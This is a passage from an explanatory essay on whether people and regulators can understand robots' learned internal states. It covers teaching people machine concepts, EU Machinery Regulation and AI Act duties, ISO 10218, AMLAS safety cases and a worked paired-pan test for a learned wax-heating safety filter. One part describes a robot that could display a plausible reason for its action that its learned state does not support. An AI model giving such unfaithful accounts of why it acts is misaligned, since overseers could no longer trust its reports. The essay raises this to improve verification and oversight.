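In these tests, a picture is used instead of a word, but its meaning depends on the projector. For the arm, the researchers computed similarity from the positions of the objects in the image, so a picture of sweets near the table's edge means "no objects here". An owner who photographs a knife beside a baby's chair might mean that knives should stay away from the baby. This robot would probably learn to keep objects away from that spot, and it might do nothing if the chair and the knife were somewhere else. The robot's interpretation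 could match the owner's on hundreds of ordinary pictures before anyone noticed the difference.

AnySafe lets users adjust how similar a situation must be to the forbidden image before the filter acts. They provide pairs of images they regard as alike, and conformal calibration, the method from the rice task, uses these pairs to set the threshold. This changes how far the ban extends around the forbidden image, but not which differences affect similarity. If the projector ignores what an object is, a stricter threshold only makes the robot avoid a larger area. The researchers also note that the method assumes images like those in the world model's training data, and that the projector needs many detailed labels.

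### Teaching people the robot's categories

People could instead learn the machine's categories. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried this with AlphaZero, a system that mastered chess by playing against itself without human supervision. They extracted new chess concepts from the network and chose positions typical of each. Four top grandmasters studied these examples and got better at solving such positions. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may encode knowledge that people do not yet have but can learn.

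This is evidence both for and against convergence, because the machine's concepts were apparently new but the experts could learn them. There were only four players, all among the best in the world at recognising patterns on a chessboard. A player can also solve the positions without being able to state the concept in words or knowing where it stops applying.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining new words for machine concepts that have no human name. Robots have learned suitable candidates, such as DeepSym's stacking bit, which "larger than" only partly describes. A made-up word would at least not suggest a meaning the bit doesn't have, and people could learn from examples when to use it.

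A robot version of the chess study would have to differ in several ways. A chess player and AlphaZero have the same complete information about the position, and a person can recreate it exactly. A robot's category may depend on forces or on movements too brief for a person to notice, and testing it takes physical trials, some of which could break things. The learners would be owners and safety inspectors with an hour to spare, so the study should recruit people like them.

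The measure of success would also have to change, because a player who has only partly understood a concept may win more games. Someone who uses a robot's category in a prohibition needs to know its exceptions, so the test should ask people to predict what the robot will do with unfamiliar objects, especially ones that look like members of the category but behave differently. The test should include a group that practises on the same objects without learning the new word, to separate the effect of the word from that of practice. If the robot is retrained, people would have to take the test again, because the word might now refer to something else.

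Bobu, Peng and colleagues suggest that a robot could teach people by showing them observations labelled with its own translation of its learned state. They propose this for cases where the robot has information the person lacks, such as the location of a useful tool that the person can't see. This works when the examples let the person perceive the difference. If the robot has an infrared camera and its category is "hot", two photographs of a pan can look identical but carry different labels, and practice won't help anyone tell them apart. The person would need to see the infrared image too.

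## What do safety rules require to be shown about a learned state?

A company that sells a learning robot in the European Union must show that the robot is safe, but no EU machinery or AI rule requires it to explain what the robot's learned state contains. The rules cover hazards, behaviour, documents and records. Some are still hard to meet if the maker knows nothing about the learned state, and one requires certain robots to tell people why they are about to act.

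### When a learned component needs an outside check

The main law is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. Several industry associations asked for its outside checks of AI systems to start at least 24 months after official guidance on the topic is finished. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed the request. Lawmakers amended how the Regulation deals with AI in July 2026 but kept its starting date.

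Makers can assess most machines themselves, including an ordinary robot arm, but not a component that has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", uses machine learning and ensures a safety function. For such a component, an independent organisation, called a notified body, has to examine the design, approve the maker's quality system or inspect the individual machine. Uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology is one ground for requiring outside assessment for a category.

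A latent safety filter would probably need an outside check, and so would its encoder, because the filter can't work without it. A policy that only decides how to grasp a cup doesn't ensure a safety function. If a conventionally programmed laser scanner stops the arm whenever someone comes near, the maker could argue that no learned component needs an outside check, even though the learned state determines almost everything the arm does.

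The Machinery Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a network that stops learning before it goes on sale. The law firm Gowling WLG concludes in *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) that any machine learning used for safety functions needs certification. Cristal Standards (2025) similarly argues that training is itself a form of evolution, whose results appear during operation. But the Regulation requires makers to assess hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour over its life, and this phrase fits a robot with a fixed network less well than one that keeps learning. If the term covers only robots that keep learning, a maker could avoid the outside check by freezing the network, although freezing an encoder doesn't restore a difference it has dropped.

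Other requirements for self-evolving machines concern behaviour. For example, the control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. Heute's *Mähroboter*, a news article on robot lawnmowers, explains that a mower that learns in use must not start mowing the pavement. An inspector can check this by watching the mower.

The Regulation also forbids changes to settings or rules, including changes the machine makes while learning, if they could create a hazard. Compliance is harder to check when retraining changes the encoder, because a filter's threshold may stay at 0.3 while different situations score above it. A list of changed settings would not include this change.

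### Records and source code

Under the Machinery Regulation, self-evolving machines that work with some autonomy must be able to record data on their safety software's decisions, and the maker must ensure that each record lasts a year. The regulation doesn't specify which data to record. The choice matters because learned states take up much less storage than images.

Suppose a filter makes ten decisions a second from a colour image of 172,800 numbers and a learned state of 512 numbers. A year of uncompressed images takes up about 54 terabytes at one byte per number, while a year of learned states takes up about 0.65 terabytes at four bytes per number. A maker who stores only the states would have a detailed record of what the filter acted on, but an investigator couldn't use it to find out what the encoder left out. To decode the states, the investigator would also need a copy of the encoder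 that produced them. The Regulation requires a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload, but the log helps with decoding only if the maker has also kept the old network.

Only a national authority can demand these records, and only to check that the machine meets the requirements. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person. Neither the driver nor a safety representative has a record that would show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. The recording requirement would help an authority investigate such a failure, but it gives the driver no right to see the data.

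Authorities can also ask for the source code or programming logic of safety software. The Regulation defines source code as software in a programming language that is "unambiguous and understandable to humans". For a neural network, the readable code may describe only the number of layers and how to train them, while the behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers. An inspector could therefore read all of the code without learning whether the network distinguishes hot wax from warm wax.

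For autonomous or sensor-fed machines, a more useful part of the technical file describes the system's capabilities and limitations and how the maker tested it. A careful maker could use this part to report which situations the encoder confuses, but the Regulation doesn't explicitly ask for that. A maker could instead write only that the robot works between 5 and 40 degrees Celsius.

### Saying what the robot will do, and why

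The requirement closest to the learned state appears under ergonomics. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine with some autonomy must communicate its planned actions, such as "what it is going to do and why", in a way operators can understand.

The first half is fairly easy, because a screen can display the planner's intended movement. The second half requires translating the learned state into a reason, and the translation may be wrong. For example, one of the wax filters lifted the pan every time, although its state contained little information about how hot each pan was. If the robot had displayed "lifting because the wax is too hot", operators would have understood the message and seen the pan rise, but the stated reason would have been unreliable.

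The Machinery Regulation requires the explanation to be comprehensible but sets no test of whether it is true. It is stricter about remote supervision of autonomous mobile machines. The supervisor must receive a "complete and accurate" view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning, and an alert when a dangerous situation is present or impending. An alert computed from the learned state would not meet this requirement if the state omitted the danger.

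### Which duties under the AI Act reach robots

The EU's 2024 AI Act sets requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires that users be able to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately, and that the instructions explain the system's known limitations. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand what it can and can't do, override it and stop it. Neither article mentions internal representations.

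The duty to document the system comes closer to covering a learned state, because the documentation must include the system's general logic, its main classification choices and what it optimises for. The makers of a robot like DeepSym could list its four codes for objects. A maker whose encoder outputs 512 continuous numbers could describe the training objective but would have no comparable list of categories.

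Most of these duties no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the Machinery Regulation to a part of the AI Act's annex where only a few articles apply, which exclude Articles 13 and 14. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems classed by their use, such as rating employees, and to 2 August 2028 for those classed by the product they belong to.

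| Robot | Rules on its AI | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Factory arm with a learned safety filter | Machinery Regulation, with AI requirements to be added | 20 January 2027; additions by 2 August 2028 |
| Surgical robot with an AI safety component | AI Act directly, alongside medical device law | 2 August 2028 |
| Warehouse robot that also rates workers | AI Act directly for the rating | 2 December 2027 |
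| Robot vacuum cleaner | Probably neither the Machinery Regulation nor the high-risk duties | – |

The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances covered by other laws on electrical or radio equipment, so it doesn't apply to the vacuum cleaner. The AI Act's high-risk duties would apply only if those other laws required an outside check for health or safety reasons. Under the Omnibus, checks for radio interference don't count. The Machinery Regulation doesn't define "household appliance", so it's unclear whether a general-purpose robot that cooks and tidies would be one.

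By 2 August 2028, the European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including transparency and human oversight. Social Europe reports that this work has started and criticises the gap until then, because the Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. The criticism is fair for areas such as data governance and bias, but the Regulation's requirements for outside checks and decision records apply from January 2027.

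The new requirements may also leave out many learned policies. Under the Omnibus, an AI system whose failure would endanger people counts as a safety component even if safety isn't its purpose. But it is high-risk only if the product also needs an outside check, and an ordinary robot arm doesn't need one. An arm with a learned policy and a conventional laser scanner could therefore still not be covered by the AI-specific rules after 2028.

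### What ISO 10218 adds

Manufacturers usually show that they meet such requirements by following technical standards. The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025, which covers the robot in Part 1 and the complete installation in Part 2. It sets requirements for functions such as stopping and limiting speed or force, and for how reliably the control system performs them, but it contains no test of a learned representation.

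A common reliability level for such functions, PL d in the related standard ISO 13849, corresponds to between one dangerous failure per million hours and one per ten million hours. Calculations of this rate mainly cover hardware faults, such as a relay that sticks. An encoder that gives hot and warm wax the same state will make the same mistake every time the situation occurs, even when every component works as designed.

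A maker who follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially cited for a law, can presume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers. The Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the Commission, recorded in its draft minutes that reviewers were checking about 670 existing standards against the new Regulation. The Commission will cite standards with restrictions where needed, particularly for new requirements such as AI safety. If it restricts ISO 10218 in this way, following the standard won't be enough for a learned safety function.

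The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers that, until suitable standards exist, they can avoid liability by basing risk assessments on current technical standards and considering the state of science and technology. Published tests of learned states could therefore matter in court before any rule mentions them. If a robot confused two situations, its maker might have to explain why it had not tried an already published test.

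### Arguing that a learned component is safe

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. In 2021, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published a method for building one around a learned component, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). It has six stages:

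1. Establish what the component does in the whole system and which hazards it could contribute to.
2. Turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the component's performance and robustness.
3. Show that the training and test data suit those requirements.
4. Train the model and justify the choices made.
5. Verify it on data that the developers did not use.
6. Integrate it into the system and test it there.

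AMLAS is voluntary and focuses on models trained on labelled examples before use, so it fits a safety classifier better than a world model that keeps learning from experience. Its requirements can refer entirely to the physical world. For example, a maker can test "Lift the pan before the wax passes 72 degrees" without identifying any learned variables. No stage is specifically about the learned state, but evidence about that state could support the argument in the fifth stage.

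### One requirement, worked through

The Machinery Regulation requires that errors in a control system's logic not lead to hazardous situations. Suppose a factory arm holds pans of wax over a hot plate, and a learned filter has to make the arm lift each pan before it passes 72 degrees. The filter reads a state of 512 unnamed numbers.

The maker first needs a list of hazards, which the Regulation already requires as part of the risk assessment. The list provides the safety labels for the mutual-information diagnostic, which could show whether the sensors distinguish safe wax from overheating wax. If they don't, no test of the encoder will help, and the robot needs another sensor.

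The maker can then prepare pairs of pans that look alike and have stood on the plate equally long, with one close to the limit and the other well below it. The maker has to heat some of the pans beforehand, because otherwise the filter could pass by tracking time instead of temperature. A separate thermometer, which the robot can't read, measures the true temperatures. The filter passes a pair only if it lifts the hot pan and leaves the cool one, so a filter that lifts every pan would fail every pair.

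This test works without named variables. The filter receives only the learned state, so if changing only the temperature reliably changes its decision, the state must carry some information about temperature and the filter must be using it. The maker doesn't have to find where in the 512 numbers that information is.

The test also needs enough pairs. If the filter passed all 20, its failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. To show a rate below 1%, it would have to pass about 300 pairs without a failure, and the result would apply only to pans, lighting and wax like those in the test. A certificate that never overstates safety would be stronger evidence, but to produce one, the maker would need to know how the physical situations behind each learned state differ in danger.

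A notified body might reasonably ask why the filter has to be learned. The Regulation requires makers to remove a hazard if they can before they add protection against it, and a hot plate that can't heat wax above 70 degrees would remove this one. This works because an engineer can limit the plate's temperature directly, but no simple limiter can detect whether an opaque bottle is about to spill. For hazards of that kind, the maker may have to rely on the learned state and on many more paired tests.
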